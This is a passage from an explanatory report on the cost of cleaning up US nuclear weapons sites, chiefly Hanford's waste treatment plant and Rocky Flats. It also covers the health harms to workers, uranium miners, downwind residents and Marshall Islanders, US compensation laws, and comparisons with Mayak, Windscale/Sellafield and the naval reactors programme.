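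The cost of cleanup depends as much on the standard as on the method. DOE can leave more contamination on land that will hold a factory than on land where people will live. GAO found that at two of the six sites it examined, DOE was cleaning some areas well enough for housing, although it expected only industry there. In Federal News Network's *The future of a cleanup site can shape the cost of cleaning it up* (2026), Nathan Anderson, who directs GAO's work on the subject, said that requirements set now influence "how much all of us are going to ultimately pay later".

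Local people may have good reasons to want the stricter standard. DOE's plans for a piece of land can change over a century, and a fence may not keep people out for that long. A cheaper standard also shifts some of the remaining risk to whoever uses the land next.

### Ageing sites, lost staff and short budgets

Contaminated buildings need roofs, ventilation, power and guards until somebody demolishes them. The cleanup office spends about $781 million a year maintaining its buildings, roads, utilities and other structures, according to GAO. That spending is around 9 percent of the office's budget and removes no waste. It is a reasonable low estimate of what each extra year costs, at least until the office closes more sites.

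The office's programme is meant to deal with deferred safety work, but the office has also put off its own maintenance. By June 2025 it reported more than $1.5 billion in repair needs. GAO describes one leaking roof that could let dangerous chemicals seep into the ground and would probably make the building more expensive to demolish. *GAO: Better data could save DOE-EM millions* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the office's request for maintenance money in 2026 was 80 percent higher than in 2020.

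Some of the old equipment could delay work across the country. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico is the only place where DOE can dispose of transuranic waste, which contains plutonium and similar elements. The plant buries the waste in an underground salt bed, and an elevator essential to that work has machinery more than 100 years old. DOE had $40 million in 2025 for a project to improve the elevator hoists and nothing in 2026, and it has asked for $72 million for 2027.

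Delays at one plant spread to others. The end date for cleaning up Hanford's central plateau has slipped 36 years, to 2126, mainly because the site's waste treatment plant is late and other services have to keep running until it finishes. Infrastructure at an Idaho site now has to last 30 years longer than DOE estimated in 2022.

Staff shortages add to the difficulty. Officials at nine of the 11 sites that GAO interviewed said they had lost key people since January 2025. The Nevada site lost about 30 percent of its staff, including the manager who knew most about where to drill groundwater monitoring wells. Some sites filled the gaps with contractors and reported little effect. At headquarters, the shortage slowed the review of cost estimates, and only four of the 15 sites had an approved lifetime estimate by May 2025.

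The largest shortfall is in Hanford's budget. DOE's legal agreements with Washington State and the EPA set deadlines for hundreds of pieces of work. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cleanup Catchup* (2025) calculates from DOE's own figures that meeting those deadlines would take $6.15 billion in 2026 and $6.76 billion in 2027. DOE's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) shows that Congress provided about $3.35 billion for 2026, or 54 percent of the state's figure, and that DOE asked for only $2.95 billion for 2027, or 44 percent.

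DOE signed the agreements, though it could respond that some of the deadlines are unrealistic. In October 2026 GAO's *Nuclear Waste* attributed part of the rising cost to requirements that DOE cannot meet and to disputes between regulators. But spending less each year does not reduce the total cost. At its 2025 budget of about $8.5 billion, the cleanup office would need 49 years to cover its share of the liability, even if the estimate never rose again. Officials expect the work to last until at least 2100, and some of their site estimates run into the 2120s.

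### The Hanford treatment plant

Hanford's most expensive construction project is the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant, which turns tank waste into glass. In 1989 DOE agreed with Washington State and the EPA to begin making glass by 1999, but it did not begin until 2025.

In 1998 DOE hired the British company BNFL to build and operate a plant for $6.9 billion. DOE cancelled the contract in 2000 after the estimate rose to $15.2 billion. At the end of that year it hired Bechtel to design, build and test a plant for $4.3 billion by 2011. Bechtel began construction in 2002, before finishing the design.

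Overlapping design and construction, which can save years on an ordinary building, was much riskier here because the waste varied from tank to tank and nobody had built a plant to treat all of it. The plan was to separate the waste in a pretreatment building, then send the small, highly radioactive part to one glass plant and the large, less radioactive part to another. Engineers had to revise the building designs after new calculations showed that an earthquake could shake the buildings harder than expected. They also struggled to show that the mixers would keep heavy particles from settling into a layer of sludge, which could collect plutonium or trap explosive hydrogen. Some of the plant's tanks were to stand in sealed rooms that nobody could enter for repairs once it started operating.

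By 2006 the estimate had passed $12 billion. In 2012 DOE stopped construction of the pretreatment building and slowed work on the high-level glass plant for a decade. DOE had taken a shortcut much like Groves's decision to skip the pilot stage, under pressure from legal deadlines, some of which it had already missed. Britain and France built full-scale copies of their waste treatment equipment, where engineers could find faults and train workers without radioactive material. GAO reports that this saved both countries significant money.

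DOE eventually bypassed the unfinished pretreatment building with a smaller system beside the tanks. This system filters out solids and removes radioactive caesium, then pipes the remaining liquid to the low-activity glass plant. A melter there heats the liquid with glass-forming materials at 2,100°F (about 1,150°C). Operators pour the molten glass into steel containers about 4 feet wide and 7.5 feet high, where it hardens.

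The plant began treating real waste in October 2025. *Vit plant continues hot commissioning* (Beaver, 2026) reported that it had turned 52,251 gallons into glass by 11 March 2026, but warned that full operation could still be years away. The first containers went into a disposal site at Hanford that spring (American Nuclear Society, *Hanford places first vitrified waste containers in disposal cell*, 2026). In May the Department of Energy announced that the total had passed 100,000 gallons and that testing with radioactive waste would continue for about another year.

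Hanford's tanks hold about 56 million gallons, so the plant had treated less than 0.2 percent of the waste. The first 100,000 gallons took about seven months, but would have taken 19 days at the average of 5,300 gallons a day that Bechtel expects in normal operation. A slow start is normal while operators test a new plant, and the pace roughly doubled in the spring. But the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises DOE, has identified a possible bottleneck that could interrupt the glass plant unless the existing systems run efficiently, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB spots possible bottleneck in Hanford's waste vitrification*.

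The current estimate for the project is $18.5 billion, with completion in September 2027. This covers less than the original contract did, since it includes the low-activity work but only the design of the high-level glass plant. Building and testing that second plant could cost up to $14 billion more, bringing the total to about $32.5 billion. The original price was $4.3 billion, or about $8 billion in 2025 dollars, so the cost would have quadrupled even after inflation.

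In 2024 GAO recommended that DOE pause the high-level plant and compare it with alternatives. DOE refused to pause, saying it would conflict with its legal deadlines. It now intends to feed the high-level waste directly to its glass plant as well. DOE's 2027 budget request would nevertheless cut construction money for the project from $612 million to $330 million.

### Glass or grout

DOE could mix much of the less radioactive waste with cement-like materials and let it harden into grout. This needs no melter and works at ordinary temperatures. DOE already uses grout for low-activity waste at Savannah River, where three large concrete units for storing it recently came in about 21 percent under budget.

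The choice at Hanford mostly concerns low-activity waste, which makes up the great majority of the volume. The existing glass plant can handle only part of it, and DOE has not decided how to treat the remaining 40 percent. GAO cites a 2020 DOE estimate that classifying some of the tank waste as low-level could save $73 billion to $210 billion by allowing cheaper treatment and disposal. GAO's March 2026 report lists a saving of up to $210 billion from grouting the remaining low-activity waste.

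The upper figure should be treated with caution. It is larger than the entire $177 billion that DOE now expects to spend on Hanford's tank waste operation, so the two numbers must rest on different assumptions about what the work would otherwise cost, and subtracting one from the other would be misleading. GAO's own conclusion, that the savings it has identified across the programme exceed $100 billion, is more useful. Even the bottom of DOE's 2020 range is more than twenty times Hanford's 2026 budget.

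Supporters of glass worry about what happens after disposal. Tank waste contains technetium-99 and iodine-129, which stay radioactive for a very long time and move easily in groundwater, and Hanford's groundwater flows to the Columbia River. Good glass holds both better than ordinary grout does. DOE also promised Washington State that it would make glass, and given DOE's record, the state has little reason to accept a cheaper substitute on trust.

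But if glass takes decades longer than grout, its advantage after disposal has to outweigh the risk of leaks during the extra years the waste stays liquid in old tanks. The melters also send some of the technetium and iodine into the exhaust gas, which the plant has to catch and treat separately. In 2017 GAO concluded that grouting the portion whose treatment is undecided could reduce some risks as well as costs.

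Much of the dispute is legal. American law generally defines high-level waste by its origin in fuel reprocessing, so liquid with fairly low radioactivity from Hanford's tanks can fall into the same category as the most dangerous sludge. Washington State regulates the hazardous chemicals in the tank waste, DOE regulates the radioactivity, and they disagree about how the rules apply to the mixture. GAO points out that commercial sites in Utah and Texas can accept waste physically similar to most of Hanford's without requiring the more expensive treatment. The shared control that followed *LEAF v. Hodel* has also caused delays.

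Disposing of the grout in other states has made a compromise possible, because it removes the threat to Hanford's groundwater. In January 2025 DOE, the EPA and Washington agreed on a plan to grout low-activity waste from 22 tanks and dispose of it elsewhere, if the law allows. DOE has tested the idea by shipping 2,000 gallons to Texas and Utah. It calls the combined plan "glass plus grout". The Hanford Site's *Event Calendar* lists an August to October 2026 public comment period on the necessary permit changes. DOE still has to decide whether to ship the waste by truck or train, and as liquid or finished grout. Estimates for the grouting, excluding transport and disposal, range from $480 million to $1.1 billion, according to a summary by Legis1.

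DOE estimates that it could save up to $18 billion by filling the emptied tanks with grout and leaving them in the ground. State officials expect to allow this for most of the tanks, but they may require DOE to dig up any that threaten health or the environment.

### Rocky Flats, the fast cleanup

Rocky Flats shows how much a quicker cleanup can save. In 1995 DOE expected the cleanup of the Colorado plant to take 65 years and cost about $37 billion. The contractor, Kaiser-Hill, finished in October 2005, and the work cost about $7 billion over ten years.

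DOE spent about $700 million a year on the actual cleanup, compared with an average of $570 million a year under the original plan, but it stopped 55 years earlier. Much of the money at such a site goes to guarding plutonium and keeping dangerous buildings safe, and those costs end when the plutonium and the buildings are gone. The contract also let Kaiser-Hill earn more if it finished early and under budget.

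DOE and its regulators decided early that most of the land would become a wildlife refuge, which allowed them to leave more contamination than they could have left under houses. They agreed to remove soil containing more than 50 picocuries of plutonium per gram (a picocurie is a trillionth of a curie) from the top three feet. An earlier plan had allowed 651 picocuries per gram, and local people had objected strongly. In return for the stricter limit near the surface, the regulators accepted looser rules farther down.

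Parts of building foundations, old pipes, two landfills and contaminated soil remain underground. DOE still treats groundwater at the site and keeps about 1,300 acres in the middle closed to the public. In 2019 a soil sample from the eastern edge contained 264 picocuries of plutonium per gram, more than five times the cleanup limit, although a second test of soil from the same spot found very little. The cheaper cleanup was less complete, and someone will have to monitor the site for as long as the contamination lasts.

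Rocky Flats also sent most of its plutonium to Savannah River and other DOE sites, and its transuranic waste to New Mexico, so part of the remaining cost now appears in other budgets. Hanford could copy the early decision about land use and the contractor's incentives, but it has tens of millions of gallons of tank waste, which Rocky Flats never had. The United States has no repository for high-level waste, so after Hanford turns its most radioactive waste into glass, the glass will have to stay in storage until one opens.

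## Who was harmed in ways that no cleanup can repay?

Uranium miners suffered the best documented harm. The government followed about 4,100 of them from the 1950s, and by 2005 roughly 490 more had died of lung cancer than death rates in their region would predict. Harm to the Marshall Islanders nearest the largest American nuclear test and to plant workers who breathed beryllium dust is also well established. Radiation added only slightly to the average plant worker's risk of cancer. Researchers still disagree about harm to people who lived downwind, especially near Hanford. DOE's environmental liability includes none of this harm because it covers only cleanup.

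### Plant workers

Workers in the weapons plants faced radiation from outside the body, radioactive dust they could inhale, and toxic materials. Beryllium, a light metal used in bombs, scars the lungs of some people who breathe its dust. In June 1948, after newspapers reported deaths among workers and neighbours of beryllium plants, the AEC set a tentative limit on exposure. Its New York office made contractors comply, although the AEC's medical division wanted to leave enforcement to the states. By September 1949 beryllium had killed at least 27 people, but nobody had fallen ill since the limit took effect. It was too early to know whether the limit worked, because the disease can take decades to appear. Doctors were still finding it among Rocky Flats workers in the 1980s.

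The nuclear weapons plants measured radiation doses from the start, but for decades the government fought most claims that the work had made people ill. In 2000, after most of the plants had closed, it conceded that the work had caused illness.

The strongest evidence on radiation comes from the International Nuclear Workers Study, which pools records from the United States, Britain and France and includes Hanford. David Richardson, Klervi Leuraud and colleagues reported in 2023 on almost 310,000 workers, of whom about 28,000 had died of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and similar tissues). They compared workers with higher and lower readings on their radiation badges, so the results aren't skewed by workers being healthier than the general public. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray, a unit of absorbed radiation. The average worker received only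 about 0.02 gray, which implies an increase of about 1 percent, and ten times that dose implies an increase of about 10 percent. The study lacked smoking histories for most workers, and badges do not record inhaled plutonium.

Cleanup exposes workers too. Lonnie Rouse spent nearly 20 years packaging plutonium and monitoring waste at Hanford, and developed a neurological disease that medical experts attributed to chemicals there. In 2018 Washington State told its agencies to presume that work at Hanford had caused certain illnesses. The Department of Energy has since filed more than 500 appeals to block state benefits and spent nearly $12 million on outside lawyers and experts, according to *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* (Giordano and Block, 2026). The department recommended approving none of the 102 new claims filed since 2023.

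### Uranium miners

Radon, a radioactive gas, seeps from uranium ore and builds up in badly ventilated mines. In 1879 two researchers found that the disease that had long killed miners in the mountains between Saxony and Bohemia was a cancer of the chest. By 1932 miners in Germany and Czechoslovakia were entitled to compensation for it as an occupational disease. American officials knew this history when the AEC offered a guaranteed price for uranium ore in 1948 and set off a mining boom in the Southwest. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work in the mines.

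ACHRE's *The Uranium Miners* reports that in 1948 Merril Eisenbud, an industrial hygienist in the AEC's New York office, recommended writing health protections into contracts with mine operators, much as the office was insisting on limits for beryllium. Headquarters refused, saying that the law gave it no authority over the mines. When the New York office said it would control radon wherever it bought uranium, headquarters took uranium purchasing away from it. Beryllium had killed people quickly, and newspapers had reported the deaths, whereas lung cancer takes ten to twenty years to appear.

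The one real scientific doubt was that the radiation dose from radon gas alone seemed too low to cause so much cancer. William Bale and John Harley resolved it in 1951. Radon decays into radioactive solids, known as radon daughters, which cling to dust and lodge in the lungs. Including them made the estimated lung dose 76 times larger.

In January of that year the Public Health Service had told the AEC that radon in the mines was probably high enough to injure miners and that ventilation would reduce it. Radon levels were ten to a thousand times the limit for factories, but the officials at the meeting thought it "unrealistic" to set a limit for mines and recommended more research.

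The Public Health Service needed the owners' permission to enter private mines, and Duncan Holaday, who directed its study, later testified that it got permission by promising not to alarm the miners. Its doctors examined the men periodically for more than twenty years. "You knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing," Holaday said in 1983. A press release in June 1952 announced that the study had found no evidence of health damage from radioactivity, but most of the men had been mining for only a few years by then. Judge Copple (1984), ruling on a lawsuit by American miners in *Begay v. United States*, pointed out that the study's own 1952 report described the deaths of the European miners.

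The earliest federal warning to the miners that ACHRE could find was a pamphlet from late 1959, which mentioned lung cancer as a possibility but did not say how large the risk was. In 1960 officials told the governors of the mining states that the miners were dying of lung cancer at several times the normal rate (*Time* put it at five times). The Labor Department announced the first enforceable federal limit in 1967, under a 1936 law.

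In 1959 the AEC had federal inspectors check the mines it leased to private operators, and it closed sections until the operators fixed them. Radon levels there fell dramatically within ten months. Officials did have some excuse for not doing more, since legal responsibility lay largely with the states, and a Colorado mining official reportedly said in 1960 that a limit proposed five years earlier would have stopped work in 98 percent of the mines. But Eisenbud had told an AEC committee in 1956 that if the price of ore did not pay for ventilation, the AEC should change the price. ACHRE found no sign that officials had relied on national security as a reason for leaving the mines unventilated.

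By 1990, 410 men in the study group had died of lung cancer, against about 75 expected. *Radon Exposure and Mortality Among White and American Indian Uranium Miners* (2009) reported 209 more deaths between 1991 and 2005. In those years, white miners were still dying of lung cancer at four times the regional rate, decades after most of them had left the mines, and American Indian miners at 3.3 times the regional rate.

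Smoking accounts for some of the miners' lung cancer but cannot explain why deaths rose with radon exposure. *Radon exposure and lung cancer* groups the miners who had never smoked by working level months, a measure that combines the concentration of radon daughters with time spent breathing them. Men with more than 1,000 working level months died of lung cancer at 6.3 times the expected rate. Below 400 there was no excess, but only 11 of these men had died of the disease, so the comparison is weak evidence about low exposures.

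*Lifetime excess absolute risk for lung cancer due to exposure to radon* (Kreuzer, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) used records of 119,709 miners in five countries, including 7,754 who died of lung cancer. Miners in the Colorado Plateau group had an average exposure of 579 working level months, three times the average for all the miners, and about 15 percent of them had died of lung cancer. The study estimated that a much lower exposure, two working level months a year from age 18 to 64, would add about five percentage points to a person's lifetime chance of dying of lung cancer.

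Radon seems to have done little harm beyond the lungs. *Radon and risk of extrapulmonary cancers* (Kreuzer, Walsh and colleagues, 2008) reported that among 58,987 German uranium miners, deaths from all cancers other than lung cancer were 2 percent above the national rate, a difference that could be due to chance. Stomach and liver cancer were somewhat more common than expected. Ordinary mine dust was a separate danger. NIOSH, the US institute for workplace health research, counted 41 deaths among white miners from silicosis and similar lung diseases, where it expected fewer than two.

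### People downwind of plants and tests

People living near Hanford learned only in 1986 that the site had released iodine-131. Most of their exposure had come through milk, and children had received the largest thyroid doses. People near 12 other deliberate releases, in Utah, New Mexico and Tennessee, did not learn of them until December 1993, according to IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' group.

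In 1988 Congress ordered a study of Hanford's effect on the thyroid. Scott Davis, Kenneth Kopecky and colleagues at a Seattle cancer centre traced people born between 1940 and 1946 in seven counties of eastern Washington and examined 3,440 of them. They estimated each person's dose from where they had lived, how much milk they had drunk and where the milk came from, and the average was 174 milligray. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study found about 20 thyroid cancers and many other thyroid problems, but people with higher estimated doses were no more likely to have them.

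Many residents rejected the result when the draft came out in 1999. A National Research Council panel thought the study was well designed but said the draft overstated the study's power to rule out an effect. In 2007 Owen Hoffman and colleagues argued that the doses were so uncertain that the findings were inconclusive, not negative. Critics objected that fallout from bomb tests in Nevada had reached the same people. The researchers replied that they still found no link after allowing for uncertain doses and Nevada fallout. They concluded in 2004 that any increase in disease was probably too small to observe.

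The dispute over doses is partly mathematical. If the random errors in estimated doses vary as much as the true doses do, some people with low doses will end up in the high-dose group and vice versa, which makes the groups more alike. In a simple linear analysis, the apparent effect shrinks by half, and researchers need twice as many people to detect it. Hanford's doses came partly from a model that gave similar people similar doses. The errors this introduces need not shrink the apparent effect, but they still make it harder to distinguish from chance. Forty-year-old memories of milk drinking add errors of both kinds.

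Studies of children treated with X-rays suggest that a dose of 174 milligray more than doubles the risk of thyroid cancer. If iodine-131 is about as harmful, Hanford would have caused roughly 11 of the 20 cancers in the study, concentrated among people with high doses. The study did not find that pattern, which is evidence against a large effect, but 20 cancers are too few to rule out that Hanford caused some of them.

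The evidence is somewhat stronger for fallout from the Nevada tests, which began in 1951. Richard Kerber and colleagues reported in 1993 on about 2,500 people who had been schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona. Those with the highest estimated doses had 3.4 times the rate of thyroid tumours, but this included benign ones, and there were too few cancers to establish a link for cancer alone. Although the AEC often warned people close to the test site, the government did not publish nationwide county-by-county estimates of iodine doses until 1997.

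### Marshall Islanders

The United States tested its most powerful bombs in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific. On 1 March 1954 the Bravo test released 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected, and fallout drifted east over inhabited atolls. Nobody had warned the 82 people of Rongelap, 18 of whom were on a nearby atoll that day. The fallout burned their skin and caused hair loss, and the Navy took about two days to evacuate them. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found no evidence that the exposure was deliberate.

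The Marshall Islanders' exposure to radiation continued after the evacuation. At the same 1956 meeting where Eisenbud called for ventilating the mines, he told the AEC's advisers that Utirik Atoll was safe to live on but by far the most contaminated place in the world. He thought it would be interesting to measure how much radioactivity its people absorbed. The AEC let the people of Rongelap go home in 1957. The first thyroid tumours appeared in 1963, and most of the children exposed on Rongelap eventually developed thyroid abnormalities. The community left in 1985 because it no longer trusted official assurances.

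Charles Land and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout would cause about 170 cancers among the roughly 25,000 people who lived in the Marshall Islands during or soon after the tests. That is 1.6 percent of all the cancers they expected in this population, but among the 82 people from Rongelap, they attributed 55 percent of expected cancers to fallout. These are projections from doses and risk factors, because the groups are too small for a reliable count of excess cancers.

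In 1986 the United States set up a $150 million fund for the Marshall Islanders as a full settlement. A tribunal created under the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

### What the compensation laws require and pay

Judge Copple held in 1984 that the government was immune from the uranium miners' lawsuit, though he wrote that their situation "cries for redress". Congress responded in 1990 with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA). At first, a miner with lung cancer had to show a radon exposure of 200 to 500 working level months, depending on age and smoking. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) considered this unjust, because many records were missing and radon had caused more than half of the lung cancers among white Colorado Plateau miners and Navajo miners in New Mexico. It recommended accepting a minimum time underground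 instead, and the law now does.

RECA expired in 2024, and the government accepted no claims after 10 June, Silversmith reported. Congress revived it on 4 July 2025 as part of a tax and spending law that passed the Senate 51 to 50, according to Kimball's *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims* (2025). The new version covers people exposed in New Mexico to the first nuclear test, 80 years earlier, and raises the payment to people downwind of tests from $50,000 to $100,000. Under the current rules, given in the Justice Department's online guide *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, claimants do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness.

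| Group | Proof required, besides a listed disease | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| People downwind of tests | Usually a year in a listed area between 1951 and 1962, or from 1944 in New Mexico | $100,000 |
| Test participants | Presence on site during an atmospheric test before 1963 | $100,000, less veterans' benefits for the same illness |
| Uranium workers | A year of covered work between 1942 and 1990, or 40 working level months in a mine | $100,000 |
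| People near Manhattan Project waste | Two years after 1948 in listed parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky or Alaska | At least $50,000, or $25,000 to survivors |

The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 04/20/2026* (2026) lists 42,594 claims approved under the old rules, worth $2.74 billion. Officials rejected 38 percent of the miners' claims they decided. The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that people had filed over 67,000 claims under the new rules and that the government had approved over 14,000 of them, for more than $1 billion. The deadline for filing is 31 December 2027.

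Congress created a separate programme for plant workers in 2000. It pays $150,000 and medical costs for cancers linked to radiation, for beryllium disease and for some cases of silicosis. A second part, added in 2004, pays up to $250,000 for illnesses caused by toxic substances. For most cancer claims, officials reconstruct the worker's dose and calculate the chance that radiation caused the disease. They approve the claim if the upper end of the uncertainty range, at 99 percent confidence, reaches 50 percent. A claim with a best estimate of 20 percent can therefore succeed if the range extends to 55 percent. Poor dose records, which made it harder for the Hanford researchers to find an effect, help claimants under this rule by widening the range. Where records are too poor for any estimate, the government can presume that the work caused any of 22 types of cancer.

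The workers' compensation programme had paid about $20 billion by 2021. Together with payments under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, that is roughly a tenth of what the Department of Energy has spent on cleanup.

Both programmes leave out people who were exposed. RECA covers neighbours of the Oak Ridge plants but not people who drank contaminated milk near Hanford, whose lawsuits against the site's contractors lasted about 25 years. An American serviceman who took part in the Bravo test can claim $100,000 under RECA if he later develops a listed cancer, but the people of Rongelap cannot, because RECA's downwind provisions apply only to tests inside the United States.

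## Did other countries in the race run up the same debt?

The Soviet Union and Britain also put off safety work at their first plutonium plants, and the Soviet plant exposed its neighbours to far more radiation than the British one did. Urgency, secrecy and self-regulation were all present at Hanford, so its history alone cannot show which cause mattered most. Comparing it with other programmes helps to separate them. The most useful comparison is with the American office that built reactors for the Navy, which was also hurried, secretive and largely its own regulator, but left much smaller cleanup costs.

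### Mayak and the Techa River

The Soviet Union began building the Mayak plant in the southern Urals in May 1946. The plant's first reactor started up in June 1948, and by August 1949 the plant had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet government then wanted more bombs faster, according to the Environment & Society Portal, which counts 17,245 workers who received radiation overdoses between 1948 and 1958. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* puts the average external dose at around 200 milligray a year or more until 1953. One year at that dose is ten times what the average worker in the International Nuclear Workers Study received over a whole career. The Soviet Union had adopted general safety rules for the plant in 1948, so ignorance of the danger can explain only part of the overexposure.

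From 1949 Mayak also poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river. Downstream were 41 villages and 23,500 people, and the villagers drank the water. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* reports a total of 76 million cubic metres of waste containing about 2.75 million curies. Hanford released 40 times as many curies into the Columbia, but most of that decayed within about a day, and the Columbia is a much larger river. About a quarter of the radioactivity in the Techa came from strontium-90 and caesium-137, which take around 30 years to lose half their radioactivity.

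Officials responded too late to prevent most of the harm. About 98 percent of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009). In August 1951 officials banned the people of Metlino, the nearest village, from using river water. The other villages got wells only in 1953 and 1954. Residents took in 95 percent of their strontium-90 between 1950 and 1953, according to *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023). Officials evacuated about 7,500 people from 20 settlements between 1953 and 1960. By then, the average dose in these settlements ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts (a unit that weights radiation by its effect on the body).

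Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, writes that officials fenced off the river and banned fishing without telling residents that the water was radioactive, so most people ignored the bans. It also says that officials moved some mostly Russian villages and left some Tatar ones behind. Distance explains at least part of that pattern. The evacuation covered villages less than 78 kilometres from the outlet, and Muslyumovo, the best-known village left behind, was 78 kilometres away. Officials also left behind Brodokalmak, which was farther downstream and mostly Russian. Muslyumovo's resettlement did not come until 2008, and Bellona reports that its people then moved only two kilometres.

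Shishkina and colleagues reconstructed doses for 48,036 people exposed through the river, a later explosion at the plant, or both. The average dose was about 0.21 gray to the bone marrow and 0.03 gray to the stomach. Marrow doses were higher because strontium behaves like calcium and lodges in bone. A person's true marrow dose could easily be three times higher or lower than the estimate. *Uncertainty of stochastic parametric approach to bone marrow dosimetry of 89,90Sr* (2024) reports that some people received as much as 8 gray, and cites an earlier finding that leukaemia was more common among villagers with higher doses.

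The explosion came in September 1957, after the cooling system failed on a tank of highly radioactive waste. It released about 20 million curies. Roughly 90 percent fell close to the site, and the rest drifted north-east and contaminated a strip about 300 kilometres long. Officials evacuated 10,200 people at various times afterwards. The 1,054 residents of the three nearest villages received an average marrow dose of 570 millisieverts. Storing waste in tanks should have been safer than pouring it into a river, but hot waste needs cooling for years, and somebody has to maintain the equipment. Hanford had a similar weakness. The cooling equipment for its boiling REDOX waste had frozen and broken a few years earlier.

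Mayak also sent waste to Karachay, a small lake on the site. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that more than 123 million curies of long-lived radioactivity were discharged into an open storage lake and other sites, about 45 times what went into the Techa. In 1967 part of the lake dried out, and the wind carried its sediment up to 75 kilometres. Workers began filling in the shallows, but contaminated groundwater later spread from the lake at 80 to 100 metres a year. As with uranium recovery at Hanford, relieving an urgent waste problem created another that was harder to fix.

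The Soviet government left Mayak off its maps until 1989. EBSCO's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste explosion* recounts that Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet émigré, published the first account of the explosion in 1976, and that the government denied the scale of the accident. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that information about the river became public only as the Cold War ended. Both superpowers hid their releases for about four decades, so the length of the secrecy cannot explain why the Soviet doses were so high. Joint American and Russian health studies began in the 1990s, but the United States stopped funding them after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and many results were still unpublished in late 2025.

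### Windscale and Sellafield

Britain made its first plutonium in two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Fans cooled each reactor by blowing air through the core and up a tall chimney. If the fuel caught fire, radioactive smoke would go up the chimney too. Terence Price, a physicist at the Harwell research laboratory, calculated what such a fire might do. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that he was first told nobody could filter two tons of air a second. He took his fears to his superiors, and Sir John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, came back from a trip to the United States convinced that the chimneys needed filters.

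By then the chimneys were well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top, 360 feet up, instead of at the base. The government had told the engineers to make Britain a nuclear power by 1952. The engineers nicknamed the filters "Cockcroft's Follies" and mocked them as an expensive and pointless delay, according to a BBC article archived by News Sniffer. Britain still tested its first bomb in October 1952.

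In October 1957, a few days after the Mayak explosion, Windscale's operators were routinely releasing energy that had built up in one reactor's graphite when the core overheated and caught fire. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) credits the filters with preventing a disaster. According to BBC News' *Windscale Piles*, officials also banned milk from nearby farms, which kept many children from drinking radioactive iodine. Hanford's neighbours had no such protection in the 1940s. *Windscale fire*, an encyclopedia article, gives an estimate of about 100 eventual cancer deaths but says epidemiological studies point to a lower number.

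Britain had no independent nuclear inspectorate until after the fire. The filters depended on a senior official inside the programme who was willing to hold up the work and had the rank to insist. Robert Peurifoy was just as willing at Sandia in 1973, but two vice presidents outranked him, and fixes to the older bombs were delayed.

The site is now called Sellafield, and its cleanup bill is rising quickly. The National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) forecast £136 billion. The latest official figure, in the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), is £190.7 billion at 31 March 2026, up from £151.2 billion a year earlier. That is roughly $250 billion, or about two-thirds of the low end of the Department of Energy's range for Hanford. The authority now expects the work to end in 2145 instead of 2120, and it has delayed emptying the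 oldest waste ponds and silos from 2046 to between 2054 and 2059. It also lacks detailed information about the design and exact contents of these ponds and silos, much as Hanford lacks full records of its burials.

The authority attributes part of the increase to tight budgets. Postponing work adds years of upkeep, as at the American sites, but it can look like a saving in the authority's accounts. This is because the authority discounts future spending, counting a pound spent later as worth less than a pound spent now. At the division mainly responsible for Britain's older power reactors, new plans moved the final clearance date from 2110 to 2130. This added £5.9 billion to expected spending but reduced the discounted liability by £0.5 billion. Sellafield's £190.7 billion falls to £82.0 billion after discounting.

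The Sellafield bill is only partly a debt from the arms race. The site still has disused buildings from weapons work in the 1950s, according to World Nuclear News' *Sellafield not achieving value for money, says public auditor*, but it also spent decades reprocessing fuel from civilian power stations. The published total does not separate the two. Civilian waste also went into ponds and silos without a plan for getting it out, even though no bomb deadline forced anyone to do this. Urgency may therefore speed up this kind of debt, but the debt may also build up without it.

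### The American naval reactors

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, or Naval Reactors, designs and maintains the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. It began in the late 1940s and had a working submarine at sea by 1955. Like Hanford, the programme was under pressure to deliver quickly, kept its designs secret, and set its own safety rules.

Naval Reactors, a single office belonging to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, has what GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) calls "cradle-to-grave responsibility", from designing a reactor to disposing of its parts and spent fuel. At Hanford, those duties were split among the AEC, its contractors and, much later, a separate cleanup office. Naval Reactors also had one head, Admiral Hyman Rickover, for more than three decades, until 1982. He could expect to still be in charge when a weakness in one of his designs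 appeared, and he could not easily blame a predecessor.

Submarine crews had the most direct interest in safety. They live a short walk from the reactor for months at a time, and a serious leak at sea could kill them, and the Navy could lose the boat. A leak from a Hanford tank moved slowly through the soil towards people who had no part in running the plant. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident.

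For fiscal 2025, Naval Reactors reported a liability of $6.5 billion, about 1.2 percent of the Department of Energy's total. The figure covers four sites in Pennsylvania, New York and Idaho, and officials describe it as an upper limit. It leaves out the Navy's share, which includes dismantling the ships and storing the spent fuel. The operation is also much smaller than Hanford's and physically different. A naval reactor keeps its fission products sealed inside solid fuel, whereas a separation plant dissolves the fuel. The naval programme would therefore probably have produced far less tank waste than Hanford even if it had been careless and Hanford had been careful.

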